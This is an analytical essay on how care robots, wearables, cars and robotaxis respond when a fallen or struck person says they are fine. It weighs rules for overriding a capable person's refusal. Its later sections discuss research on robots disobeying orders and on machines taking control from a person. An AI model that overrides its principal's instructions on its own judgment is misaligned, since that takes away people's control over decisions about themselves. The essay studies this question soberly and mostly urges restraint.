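In all 25 physical trials the researcher let the deadline pass, so the trials show only what happens when nobody answers. Meng and colleagues demonstrated "okay", "help", "stop" and "reset" on video and report that all four worked, but they didn't include these commands in the logged trials. The response to "okay" matters most when an injured person denies being hurt, but there is less evidence for it than for the response to silence.

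No older people took part, and the researchers didn't test ordinary activities that should not set off an alarm, such as sitting down quickly or dozing on a sofa. They expect dozing to be a common problem, because closed eyes alone start a check and a sleeper may not hear the question. If the sleeper doesn't answer within 60 seconds, the robot sounds an alarm. This partly explains why saying "okay" is enough to end a check. People will unplug a system that starts checks this readily unless they can end them easily.

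### Robots that listen for any reply

*A ROS-Based Multi-Modal Architecture for Fall Detection and Response* (Zoughalian, Tarakli and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot, tested at Sheffield Hallam University, that looks for a person after a possible fall. When a smartwatch detects a hard impact followed by stillness, the robot drives to four places in the flat in turn until its camera finds someone on the floor. It then asks "Are you alright?" and "Do you need help?"

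A language model classifies the reply as "responsive" or "unresponsive". In the trials, participants either said something like "I'm fine" or kept silent, and the robot classified every case correctly. This shows only that the model could tell speech from silence. No participant reported an injury, though someone who answered "no, I think I've broken my hip" would also be responsive in the ordinary sense of the word. For now the robot only logs the classification, but the researchers plan to add alerts to caregivers.

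Eight adults aged 24 to 31 each acted out two falls onto a mat and two harmless movements, kneeling and lying down on a couch. The system handled 90.6% of the trials correctly, which matches 29 of 32. The published rates imply that the watch missed one fall and that the robot mistook two harmless movements for falls. In a small laboratory with few places to search, the robot took an average of 27 seconds to find the person and another 16 to classify the answer.

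Yoon (2026), in *Ask Before It Tells*, designed a bedside robot called Nuni to respond to signs of distress, such as staggering or clutching the chest, by asking a question instead of immediately calling for help. Nuni shows a written prompt for 2.5 seconds, waits 8 seconds, and then repeats both steps. If the person hasn't responded after about 21 seconds, it sends an alert. Any valid response, including a wave, prevents the alert.

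Treating a wave as reassurance seems risky for somebody on the floor, because people also wave to attract help. The controller has no separate response for "yes, I need someone", so a wave for help would have the same effect as one meant to reassure. Nuni also ignores responses given while the first prompt is still on the screen, so a person who answers very quickly has to answer again. Yoon cites a voice-based fall monitor with a better rule, which escalates if the person doesn't answer or gives a negative answer.

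Yoon tested the two halves of Nuni separately. The controller passed all 13 of its trials, in which Yoon bypassed the camera and sent it artificial signals. With the better of the two types of camera software, the robot would have asked a question in 12 of 16 clips of one actor in distress, but not in the other four. The software recognised only one of the four clips in which the actor clutched their chest. The robot would also have asked unnecessarily in two of eight normal clips. Nobody has yet tested whether people understand the prompts or find the timing acceptable.

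*Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) describes a robot that follows residents around a care home. If it detects a fall, it stops to avoid injuring the person further and begins a spoken assessment. It can then carry out the person's requests, such as fetching an object. This would help someone who wanted their glasses or phone, but what they ask for may have little to do with how badly they are hurt.

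### Watches, phones and cars

Far more people own a watch that can check whether they are hurt than a robot that can. After a hard fall, an Apple Watch taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and offers to call the emergency services. The wearer can dismiss the alert by tapping "I'm OK". If she doesn't respond but the watch detects movement, it keeps waiting. It calls automatically only if she has been still for about a minute and doesn't cancel the countdown that follows.

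The woman in the kitchen got up slowly, so a watch of this kind would probably not have called anyone for her even if she had said nothing. Her movement would have had much the same effect as saying she was uninjured. It is reasonable evidence that she is conscious, but it does little to rule out bleeding.

When Apple's crash detection senses a severe car crash, the iPhone shows an alert and calls the emergency services after 20 seconds unless the user cancels. False alarms are one reason to allow cancelling. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that emergency dispatchers in Colorado were receiving many false crash alerts from skiers' phones and watches.

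In a severe crash, the European eCall system calls 112, the European emergency number, without first asking whether anyone is hurt. Sensors such as those that fire the airbags trigger the call, and the car sends its location. Occupants can also start a call with a button. New types of car and light van in the European Union have had to include eCall since the end of March 2018. The call opens a voice link, so a driver who feels fine can say so to a trained operator, who can ask more questions, listen to how she sounds and decide what help to send.

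Under eCall, a driver's statement that she is uninjured still counts, but a person judges it, and only after the car has called for help. This suits a serious crash better than a stumble in a kitchen. Crashes bad enough to fire an airbag are rare, so an automatic call each time is tolerable. They also happen on public roads, where calling for help intrudes less on the driver's privacy than it would in her home.

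#### Estimating injury from the crash itself

Some cars also send data that lets a computer estimate how likely a severe injury is. *Identification and Validation of a Logistic Regression Model for Predicting Serious Injuries Associated with Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Kononen, Flannagan and Wang, 2011) describes a model for making this estimate, built from American crash records. The model uses the sudden change in speed, the direction of the impact, whether there was more than one impact, seat-belt use, the type of vehicle, and whether the occupants include a woman or anyone aged 55 or over. It doesn't use anything the occupants say.

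It estimates the chance that at least one person in the vehicle has an Injury Severity Score of 15 or more. This score combines the worst injuries from up to three body regions, and 15 is a common threshold for major trauma. The researchers set the alert at a probability of 20%, the level a CDC expert panel had recommended in 2008 for treating a crash as high-risk.

At that threshold the model flagged 40% of the vehicles with a severely injured occupant and 2% of the others. An alert therefore multiplies the odds of severe injury by about 20. If there is no alert, the odds fall by only about 39%, which is weak evidence that no one is severely injured.

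Suppose the model gives a risk of 20% and the only occupant says she is fine. If her answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, as it might after a fall, the odds drop from 1:4 to 1:8, a risk of about 11%. A dispatcher could believe she was being honest and still have good reason to send an ambulance. A robot with data on how hard a person had fallen could make the same calculation, but nobody seems to have built a comparable model for falls at home.

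The devices differ most in what they do with a reassuring answer.

| Device | If the person says they are okay | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot dog (Meng and colleagues) | The check ends | Alarm after 20 to 60 seconds |
| Humanoid robot (Zoughalian and colleagues) | It logs "responsive" | It logs "unresponsive" |
| Bedside robot (Yoon) | It stands down, as it does for any valid reply | Alert after about 21 seconds |
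| Apple Watch, hard fall | The alert closes | Call after about a minute without movement and a countdown |
| iPhone, severe crash | The user can cancel the call | Call after 20 seconds |
| eCall, severe crash | The call goes ahead and an operator hears the answer | The call goes ahead with the car's location |

### What happens after a robot hits someone

Robotaxis and delivery robots sometimes knock people down, and some of those people get up and leave. The law on human drivers sets a minimum standard for comparison. In California, where several of the recent cases happened, a driver in a collision that injures someone must stop, give their details and provide reasonable assistance. Under Section 20003 of the state's Vehicle Code, that assistance includes arranging transport to a doctor or hospital if the need for treatment is apparent or the injured person asks to be taken.

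Where a driver must arrange transport for an injured person who either asks for it or visibly needs treatment, a pedestrian who says "I'm fine" hasn't asked, but the driver still has to notice a bleeding head. British law requires less. Under section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver must stop and exchange details, and in injury cases must show proof of insurance or report the collision to the police within 24 hours, but the section doesn't require the driver to give first aid or call an ambulance. A driverless car can't examine a pedestrian and judge whether she needs treatment, so in practice the company has to do this through remote staff or people it sends to the scene.

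#### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had crossed the road from between two stopped vehicles. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her. She stood up immediately and walked to the pavement, and Waymo called the emergency services.

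*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, states that a Waymo remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that witnesses called 911. Both could be true, since several people may call about the same accident.

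Accounts also differ on whether she was hurt. Police told Fox News that the child was not injured (*Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California*, 2026). Axios reported that emergency crews had examined her with a parent present and reported no injuries (*Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026). But Waymo's crash report to the road safety regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), says the pedestrian "reported minor injuries", and the NTSB says the same. It adds that she didn't need an ambulance to take her to hospital. Perhaps a bruise started to hurt later, or the police and the company differed on what counts as an injury.

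Waymo called for help although the girl had got up and walked away. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB quotes her, so this is not a clear case of an operator doubting someone who says they are unhurt. Calling was surely right for a child of nine, who could not be expected to judge her own injuries or to refuse care on her own authority. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating Waymo's actions after the collision as well as how the car drove. Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), lists the company's "post-impact response" as part of the investigation.

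#### An injured rider who declined help

On 8 May 2025 in San Francisco, the rider of an electric scooter ran into the side of a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move, finished its right turn and stopped a short way down the road without touching the rider again. The rider refused help but did not deny being injured.

According to Zoox's report, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), a member of its operations team met the rider on the pavement. The rider described a chipped tooth and jaw pain, declined medical attention, exchanged details and rode away. Nobody called the police. Engadget's *Zoox issues another software recall for its robotaxis* confirms that the company offered medical attention.

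The rider admitted being hurt, so Zoox did not have to detect a false report. It offered care, which the rider, an adult, declined. A considerate human driver would have done roughly the same. But a fall that chips a tooth involves a blow to the head, and the published part of the report doesn't mention anyone asking about a blackout or memory loss, or telling the rider what symptoms to watch for. The company's employee may have done both without recording it.

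A robot has to detect a person on the ground before it can ask whether they are hurt, and the robotaxi could fail to do so. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a Zoox vehicle that was stopped or barely moving could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. Zoox paused its driverless vehicles and updated the software on all 270 affected vehicles. A separate system on the cars detects impacts and alerts remote staff.

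#### Delivery robots

Sidewalk delivery robots are slower and lighter than cars, but people they hit seem to have fewer ways to report it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an Uber Eats robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington, 25, from behind at a street corner. She kicked it, and it came at her once or twice more. She walked away when the light changed and was "ultimately fine". When she tried to complain, nobody she called seemed to know which government agency, if any, was responsible.

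In an older case at Arizona State University, a delivery robot from the company Starship reversed into an employee and knocked her over. The police report, quoted in the AI Incident Database, says she had lower back pain, a four-inch cut on her arm and trouble walking. Firefighters treated her at the scene, where she declined further medical help, and another employee then took her to the campus medical centre. If the robot's operator had recorded only that she declined further help, the record would have wrongly suggested that she didn't want any more care.

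According to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, a Starship employee asked the police for the pedestrian's contact details so that he could offer her insurance information and promotional codes.

#### What a record of the answer would show

NHTSA can investigate a robotaxi collision partly because companies have to report such crashes to it. Home robots have no equivalent. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) imagine a grandmother whom a neighbour finds collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders aimlessly. The robot was supposed to call for help. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why it hadn't, and the manufacturer might not be able to tell them. Winfield and colleagues want investigators to examine such accidents as thoroughly as air crashes, to prevent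 further accidents rather than assign blame.

If a robot accepts "okay", there is another possible explanation for the grandmother's case. It may have detected the fall, asked the question and ended the check because of the answer it received. The robot dog in Sydney logs the evidence it received, the commands it recognised and the times of both, but it doesn't store sound or pictures, to protect privacy. An investigator could learn from the log that the software had registered "okay" at 15 seconds, but not whether she had said "I'm not okay."

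## Rules for deciding whether to accept the statement

A robot that ends its check when someone says "okay" is following a rule, and its designers could have chosen a different one. Four rules cover most of the possibilities:

1. Always accept: the robot treats "I'm fine" as true and does nothing more.
2. Precaution: it escalates whenever it can't exclude a serious injury.
3. Expected harm: it escalates when the harm a call would probably avert is greater than the cost of calling.
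4. Conditional acceptance: a capable, informed refusal limits which steps the robot may take, and expected harm decides among the rest.

### Always accepting and always calling

If the robot always accepts the statement, people can predict what it will do and have no reason to hide a fall from it. But it would give the same weight to "I'm fine" from a woman who has forgotten her fall as from one who can describe it in detail.

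A precautionary rule has the opposite problem, because it leads to too many calls. Of the alert patients on warfarin who had hit their heads and had no recorded symptoms, 2.7% had a serious problem. A robot that called for help for every such patient would make about 37 calls (1 ÷ 0.027) for each serious case. Taken literally, the rule would require a call after every fall, because no answer or examination reduces the risk to zero.

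Calling also has risks, because the crew may be away when another patient has a cardiac arrest. Meng and colleagues cite research showing that false alarms make people trust a system less and pay less attention to its later alarms. A robot that called 37 times to find one serious case might get a slower response to that case. Precaution makes more sense where calls are rare and the stakes are high, as in a severe car crash, or where the speaker is a child who can't judge her own injuries.

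### Weighing expected harm

The third rule needs three quantities. Let *p* be the risk of serious injury after the person has denied being hurt, *L* the harm that a call would avert if she is seriously injured, and *C* the cost of the call to her and to others. The robot should call when:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

*L* includes only the harm that a call could prevent. A bleed that would kill her even if she reached hospital raises *p* but lowers the average *L*.

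Suppose the woman in the kitchen did hit her head and her blood thinner is warfarin, so that *p* is 2.7%. If *C* is a twentieth of *L*, the threshold is 5% and the robot should not call. If *C* is a hundredth of *L*, the threshold is 1% and the robot should call. The decision changes when *C* is about 1/37 of *L*, because the robot would make about 37 such calls for each serious case it found. The rule amounts to asking whether helping one seriously injured person justifies making 37 calls.

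Better medical data would not settle whether to accept the statement. The 2.7% comes from about 53 patients with serious problems, so the true risk could plausibly be from 2.0% to 3.5%. Across that range, the value of *C*/*L* at which the verdict changes moves only from 1 in 50 to 1 in 29, whereas reasonable people could disagree about *C*/*L* by a factor of ten or more.

Knowing that she has no symptoms would change the robot's decision only if *C*/*L* were between about 1 in 37 and 1 in 23, because the risk was 2.7% for alert patients on warfarin without recorded symptoms and 4.3% for all alert patients on warfarin. If *C*/*L* is below that range, the robot should call even though she feels well, and if it is above, the robot shouldn't call for a typical alert patient even before hearing her answer.

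The calculation is more useful when the robot has several options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sending an ambulance would avert 80 units of harm to a seriously injured person but has drawbacks equivalent to 5 units, while calling a nurse would avert 60 and has drawbacks equivalent to 1. At a risk of 2.7%, calling the nurse has a net benefit of 0.6 units (0.027 × 60 − 1) and sending the ambulance has a net loss of 2.8. The ambulance is the better choice only when the risk is above 20%. A robot that can call only an ambulance would do nothing for this woman, although calling a nurse would have been worthwhile.

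### Why no study supplies the ratio

*L* is the difference between how the same injured person would fare with and without the call. The follow-up studies of people who stayed at home can't be used to measure it because they have no fair comparison group. A trial could measure *L* by randomly assigning people who had fallen to get an ambulance or nothing, but an ethics committee probably wouldn't approve it for anyone who might be bleeding inside the skull.

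A researcher can add up the ambulance bills and hours of crew time in *C*, but *C* also includes strangers in the woman's kitchen, her daughter finding out, and the chance that she will switch the robot off next time. To compare these with a death or a disability, somebody has to decide how bad each is, and one person may dread an ambulance far more than another does.

Guidelines give a rough idea of what some experts would accept. Under NICE's advice, a telephone helpline would send the woman to an emergency department if she took warfarin and had hit her head. If that advice was based on weighing expected harm, and 2.7% is about right for her, it implies that *C*/*L* is below 1 in 37. But a caller can ignore a helpline's advice and stay at home, so *C* is lower for that advice than for sending an ambulance the woman has refused.

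The robot could set the ratio partly by asking the woman, before any fall, how many unnecessary visits she would put up with to avoid one missed serious injury. An answer of "ten" would imply a ratio of 1 in 10. Most people have never thought about this, so her answer would probably depend on how the robot asked. It would also leave out the harm to other patients, who may need the ambulance.

### Whether autonomy is a cost or a limit

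Under the expected-harm rule, overriding a capable person's refusal is another disadvantage of calling for help, along with the bill and the lost privacy. If it counts as a tenth of the harm a call would avert, and the other disadvantages are ignored, the robot should override a capable woman's refusal when her risk is 12% but not when it is 8%. If the possible harm is death, *L* is so large that even a fairly small risk would justify overriding her refusal, so her right to refuse would protect her mainly when little was at stake.

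Conditional acceptance instead treats autonomy as a limit on the robot's options. If the woman is capable, has heard the warning and still refuses a call, the robot removes that call from its list. It then chooses the remaining step with the greatest expected benefit, such as offering to ring a nurse or staying in the room. If she lacks capacity, the robot puts the call back on the list but should still prefer a milder step that would work equally well.

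Limits produce an awkward jump at the threshold of capacity. A woman who only just has capacity keeps full control at a risk of 40%, while one who falls slightly short may lose it at 3%. Clinicians often disagree about capacity, so the result may depend on who assesses her. Weighing avoids the jump, because slightly weaker capacity could simply weaken the case against overriding her. But it also gives the robot a reason to override people who have plainly understood the danger. The sliding scale of capacity reduces the conflict, but it makes the most dangerous refusals the hardest to establish as valid.

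The case for a limit is strongest if the robot's estimates are poor. A designer can make the robot override a refusal just by entering a larger *L*, and the woman would never see the number. She can understand a rule that the robot must not call an ambulance if she is capable of deciding and refuses one, and she can hold the company to it.

### Two early programs, MedEthEx and EthEl

From 2005, the computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and a colleague developed MedEthEx, a program that advised health workers on a single dilemma. When a competent adult rejected a recommended treatment, the worker could either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The paper *MedEthEx* presents the program as a first step towards machines that can deal sensitively with people who need care.

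MedEthEx scored each option from −2 to +2 on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and promoting welfare (beneficence). It then subtracted one option's scores from the other's. Suppose trying again to persuade the patient scores −1 on autonomy and +1 on avoiding harm, while accepting the refusal scores +1 and −1. Trying again is then 2 points worse for autonomy and 2 points better for avoiding harm, so the program needs a principle to choose between the options.

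The program learned that principle from examples. The Andersons took the correct verdicts from cases discussed by Buchanan and Brock, the philosophers who defended the sliding scale of capacity. The Andersons gave the program four of the 18 cases their scheme allowed, along with the same four reversed as examples of wrong verdicts. The program started by assuming that any option was preferable to any other, and added conditions until the principle excluded every wrong verdict and kept every right one. It then gave the answer ethicists agreed on in the other 14 cases.

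According to the principle it learned, a health worker should challenge a refusal if both of these are true:

- the patient's decision is not fully autonomous
- accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm, or a severe violation of the duty to promote welfare

A decision counted as "fully autonomous" only if the patient understood enough and was free of outside constraints, such as pressure or lack of money, and inner ones, such as pain, irrational fear or values likely to change. A woman who refused an ambulance because of the bill would fail this test even if she reasoned well. That is acceptable if the only consequence is that someone talks to her again, since she might learn that she could afford it.

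The second program, EthEl, could act on its own. It reminded patients to take their medicine and decided when to report a refusal to an overseer, usually a doctor. The overseer entered the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how many hours it would take for that harm to occur or that benefit to be lost. As time passed, the scores for harm and lost benefit changed until the principle favoured a reminder and, if the patient ignored it, a report. EthEl would therefore report a missed dose that could do considerable harm within hours sooner than one that mattered little.

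EthEl's design treated reporting a patient as equivalent to trying again to persuade her. But a second conversation takes a few minutes of the patient's time, whereas a report discloses her refusal to someone else. The program learned from examples of when a second conversation was justified, and those examples don't show that a report was justified too.

Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, a later article by the Andersons, describes how they programmed the principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could find a patient, bring the medicine and email the overseer. The article's version is stricter towards the patient because it omits the condition that the patient's decision must not be fully autonomous. Under this version, the robot should challenge a competent adult whenever accepting the refusal would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote welfare. This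 may simply be a shortened version for general readers, but a designer who copied it would have removed the protection for refusals by competent patients.

#### Later versions and criticism

The Andersons later extended the method to falls and similar emergencies, at least in outline. In slides published by Internet2 (2017), an eldercare robot could detect "persistent immobility" and whether someone had ignored a warning. It scored six actions on seven duties. Warning the patient scored −1 on respect for autonomy and notifying someone scored −2, which favored trying a warning first. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the method on both a simulated and a real robot.

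*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) gives a clearer example of counting a loss of autonomy against an action. A person driving alone is about to hit a bale of hay, can't change lanes, and has started to brake with another vehicle close behind. Compared with leaving the driver alone, taking control scores 2 points worse on autonomy, 4 points better on preventing imminent harm to people, and 1 point better on preventing a collision, so the car should take over. Mill might agree, because there is no time to warn the driver, but the scores don't account for whether a warning was possible.

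Anderson and Anderson also argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree about what is right. Ethicists disagree about overriding a capable person's refusal for their own good, so by this standard the robot shouldn't make that decision. But it can't avoid having some effect, because if it does nothing, the woman stays at home, and if it asks a human to decide, it has already told someone about her fall.

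Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, makes three criticisms of the Andersons' approach:

- It relies on ethical experts, although reasonable people disagree about ethics and the people affected should have a say.
- Its three duties are too coarse. They don't separate physical health from mental well-being, for example, and they leave out dignity and privacy.
- Its rules can't adapt to what a particular patient cares about.

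Misselhorn proposes a robot that learns each user's priorities. Researchers would first interview older people about the values that matter in their care and turn conflicts between those values into short scenarios. During training, the robot would ask its user to choose between options in these scenarios. It would then keep adjusting as the user commented on its decisions. In one scenario, someone isn't moving and the robot must decide how often and how obtrusively to intervene. A person afraid of an accident might welcome frequent checks that would annoy someone more independent.

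A profile like this could provide a personal estimate of *C*/*L* for the expected-harm rule, but nobody had built the system when Misselhorn described it. Some older people think they don't deserve treatment because they feel useless to society, and a robot that learns from them could record this as a preference not to be helped. Misselhorn suggests discussing such attitudes in interviews and focus groups, but a robot alone with one user would find it hard to tell them from a settled preference. A profile is also a prediction of what the woman would want. If she says "don't call anyone" and her profile predicts that she would welcome a call, the robot has a reason to ask her about the difference, but not to ignore what she has just said.

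#### A simulation from 2025

No system from 2025 or 2026 seems to have taken on EthEl's task of deciding when to report a refusal. The closest recent work concerns robots that refuse dangerous orders. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) simulated a robot that receives commands of uncertain risk and can obey, refuse in one of four ways, ask for clarification or suggest something safer.

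They compared several ways of training the robot. One used a filter that removed the option to obey whenever the risk was high. Another let the robot obey risky commands but penalised it during training for safety violations above a set limit. The filter eliminated unsafe obedience and did less damage to trust, while the penalty made the robot conservative and worse at its tasks. The choice is similar to deciding whether autonomy should be a fixed limit or one factor to weigh against others, except that here the limit protects safety. A robot that used conditional acceptance would need the opposite kind of filter, one that removed calls a capable person had ruled out.

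The simulation overstates how much a robot learns by asking questions. Each request for clarification halves the simulated robot's uncertainty about the risk, but asking a woman in a kitchen the same question again straight away may tell the robot almost nothing. The simulated people are also simple, because their trust rises and falls according to formulas that Kuzmenko and Shvai fitted to people's ratings of written scenarios.

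### When an order may be a mistake

"Don't call anyone" is also an order, and the woman may have been wrong to give it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes mathematically when a robot should follow an order that may not serve the person who gave it. In the paper's model, the person knows what she values but sometimes chooses badly, and the robot has to work out her values from her orders. It can then obey, or do whatever seems best by its estimate of her values.

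They measure the benefit of disobedience as the "autonomy advantage", meaning the robot's autonomy and not the person's:

autonomy advantage = expected value of the robot's action − expected value of the action she ordered

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it does better unless the person's orders are always the best ones. On its own, this would be a reason not to treat "I'm fine, don't call anyone" as final.

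The result depends on the robot having the right model of what the person cares about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some of those things from the robot's model. The robot then obeyed less often than it should have, and it could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant considerations instead, the robot obeyed more often and still gained from being able to disobey. They conclude that robots should eventually judge which orders to follow, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

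A home robot could easily have the faulty kind of model. If its software represents health and money but not the fear of moving into a care home, it can explain the woman's refusal only as a mistake. It would then override her with great confidence because its model left out her main reason.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect when its model of a person is incomplete. The robot first obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether each one fits its model. If many don't, the robot concludes that the model is missing something and keeps obeying. This could work for requests about tea and television, but a robot can't wait through a woman's first ten falls to learn how she refuses help. The robot may also learn little from her everyday orders about how she feels about hospitals.

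The model also misrepresents mistakes about hidden injuries, because it assumes that people make large mistakes much less often than small ones. With Milli and colleagues' setting, a person with two options chooses the worse one 38% of the time if it is worse by one unit, but only 0.7% of the time if it is worse by ten. A robot using the model would therefore conclude that a woman who refuses an ambulance is very unlikely to be making a fatal mistake. But if she can't feel the bleeding, the danger doesn't affect her choice, so she is as likely to refuse when the mistake would kill her as when it would waste an afternoon. The theory supports caution about overriding people's values, but it can't be used to decide how far to trust their knowledge of their own injuries.

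### Accepting for now and asking again

Unlike an ambulance crew, which has to leave for the next patient, a household robot can accept the woman's answer for the moment, stay nearby and check on her later. It doesn't have to decide straight away whether she is injured.

Suppose her risk is 2.7% and the robot checks on her during the next day. By then, half of the seriously injured people like her would show a sign, such as muddled speech, and so would 5% of the uninjured. These figures are illustrative, as no study gives them for a robot in a home. If she shows no sign, the likelihood ratio is about 0.53 (50% ÷ 95%) and her risk falls to 1.4%. If she shows one, the ratio is 10 and her risk rises to 22%. Under the expected-harm rule with a threshold of 5%, the robot would leave her alone in the first case and call in the second.

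Waiting also delays treatment, so we assume that a call after a recheck averts only three quarters of the harm an immediate call would. The table compares three policies for 1,000 people like her, of whom 27 are seriously injured. The last two columns show the total net benefit, measured in units equal to the burden of a single call.

| Policy | Calls | Net benefit if *C*/*L* is 1 in 20 | Net benefit if *C*/*L* is 1 in 100 |
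|---|---|---|---|
| Accept and never check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call for everyone at once | 1,000 | −460 | 1,700 |
| Accept, then recheck | 62 | 140 | 950 |

On these assumptions, rechecking is the best policy if *C*/*L* is between about 1 in 56 and 1 in 6. If the ratio is lower, the robot should call at once, because rechecking would find only half of the injured and find them late. Rechecking is therefore best for much of the middle range, where people are most likely to disagree about the ratio, but someone still has to choose one.

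Asking again later would help only with injuries that get worse or become easier to notice. It wouldn't reveal a broken wrist that the person is hiding, unless the robot sees her try to lift a kettle. The questions should also change, because asking "are you okay?" repeatedly will mostly annoy her. The robot could instead ask what she has eaten since the fall, which tests her memory.

#### How often to check

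The hospital timetable in the NICE guideline would require 17 checks in the first day. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an uninjured woman would have a 58% chance of at least one. Keeping that chance at 5% over the day would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% per check. The robot should therefore respond to a doubtful sign by asking another question or waiting briefly, and call for help immediately only for a severe sign, such as being unable to wake her.

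Checks are hardest at night, because a proper check means waking her, and on that timetable she would wake several times. She may prefer one check at bedtime and one in the small hours. While she is awake, the robot should ask what to do if it can't wake her later, for example, "If you don't answer me at two o'clock, may I ring your daughter?" If she agrees, the robot has her permission to make that call that night.

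#### What rechecking costs in privacy

Seventeen one-minute checks would take up 17 minutes of the woman's day, while a camera following her around the house would take up the whole day. The robot could wait in the hall with its camera off and come in at agreed times. It would miss a collapse between checks, so she might choose to leave its microphone on to detect a heavy thud or a call for help. She should also be able to end the checks.

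The loss of privacy from rechecking can easily outweigh the benefit. In the example with a ratio of 1 in 20, rechecking reduces the expected harm per person by only 0.14 of the harm of an unwanted call. If a woman would find a day of checks more than about a seventh as bad as an unwanted call, the expected-harm rule favours leaving her alone. The robot could reduce the loss of privacy by keeping a short written note of each check, such as "walked to the sink steadily at 3 p.m.", and deleting it after a few days.

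### Five people who say they are fine

The rules differ most clearly when the robot applies them to different people:

- A sober cyclist of 25 falls off his bike, says he is fine and wants to ride on.
- The woman in the kitchen has hit her head and takes warfarin. She is alert, explains the danger correctly and still says "don't call anyone."
- A drunk man has a wound on his scalp. He says nothing hurts and waves the robot away.
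- A woman says she is fine but asks what happened every few minutes.
- A terminally ill man of 82 slides off his bed. He has told everyone, including the robot, that he never wants to go back to hospital.

The risks in the table come from the closest groups in earlier sections. Those for the cyclist and the terminally ill man are chances of hospital admission, while the other three concern head injuries.

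| Person | Rough risk after "I'm fine" | Expected harm, *C*/*L* 1 in 20 | Expected harm, *C*/*L* 1 in 100 | Conditional acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 1.3% | Don't call | Call | Warn him and let him go |
| Woman in the kitchen | 2.7% | Don't call | Call | Offer a nurse, stay, ask again later |
| Drunk man | 4% to 8% | Unclear | Call | Check his capacity first |
| Woman who repeats her question | 14% | Call | Call | Call, unless this is normal for her |
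| Terminally ill man | 6% | Call | Call | Ask about pain, offer his usual nurse |

A robot that always accepted the statement would leave all five people alone, while one that followed the precautionary rule would call for help in all five cases. Neither rule depends on how the five people differ.

A ratio as low as 1 in 100 is demanding, because it requires the robot to call an ambulance for the cyclist, a healthy young man who feels no pain and whose risk is barely above the threshold. Even 1.3% may overstate his risk, since hospitals admitted none of the people hurt in traffic accidents in the Swedish study. He is also about to ride away, so the robot can't recheck him. The most useful thing it can do is tell him which symptoms mean he should see a doctor and suggest that he tell a friend about the fall.

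The drunk man's "nothing hurts" could put his risk just below a threshold of 5%, if the robot can take it to mean that he has no headache. About 8% of the drunk patients in Denver who had a mark on the head had an important injury, but only 4.3% of those without a headache did. Under conditional acceptance, the robot would check whether he can explain why a head wound is dangerous and say who will be with him tonight. If he can, it should respect his refusal and offer to keep checking. If he only repeats "go away", the English presumption of capacity still applies, but his drinking and his wound give the robot good reason to ask a clinician to speak to him.

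The woman who repeats her question is the clearest case against treating "I'm fine" as final. Her memory loss casts doubt on both her denial and her refusal. The 14% figure used for her comes from people on warfarin, so it could be too high, but the true figure would have to be less than half that to fall below the 5% threshold. If she has dementia and asked the same question yesterday, the robot should ring someone who knows her before it calls an ambulance.

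The rules differ most in the case of the terminally ill man. Under the expected-harm rule with a standard value for *L*, the robot calls an ambulance at either ratio. The result changes if *L* reflects what he wants, since he may see little benefit in a longer life and great harm in dying on a ward. Under conditional acceptance, the robot reaches that same result without a calculation, provided he made his decision while capable and informed. The robot can still offer him help, because he may want pain relief even though he has refused hospital. If he has broken his hip, a palliative care nurse could treat the pain at home.

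The robot would also treat him differently under the two versions of the Andersons' principle. It would accept his refusal as fully autonomous under the original version, but challenge him under the shorter one in Scientific American, because accepting the refusal would fail to prevent harm.

#### Changing a robot that treats "okay" as final

The first rule, always accepting the statement, would change nothing for the robot dog in Sydney, which already stops its countdown when someone says "okay". Under the precautionary rule, the robot would continue the countdown and raise the alarm after every fall it detected. Someone at the other end would then have to listen to the person's answer and decide what to do, as happens with eCall.

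The expected-harm rule would need more work, because the robot's designers would first have to find out how often people with a given score are injured. If the person said "okay", the robot would then roughly halve its estimate of the odds of injury and compare the result with a threshold for each person it could contact.

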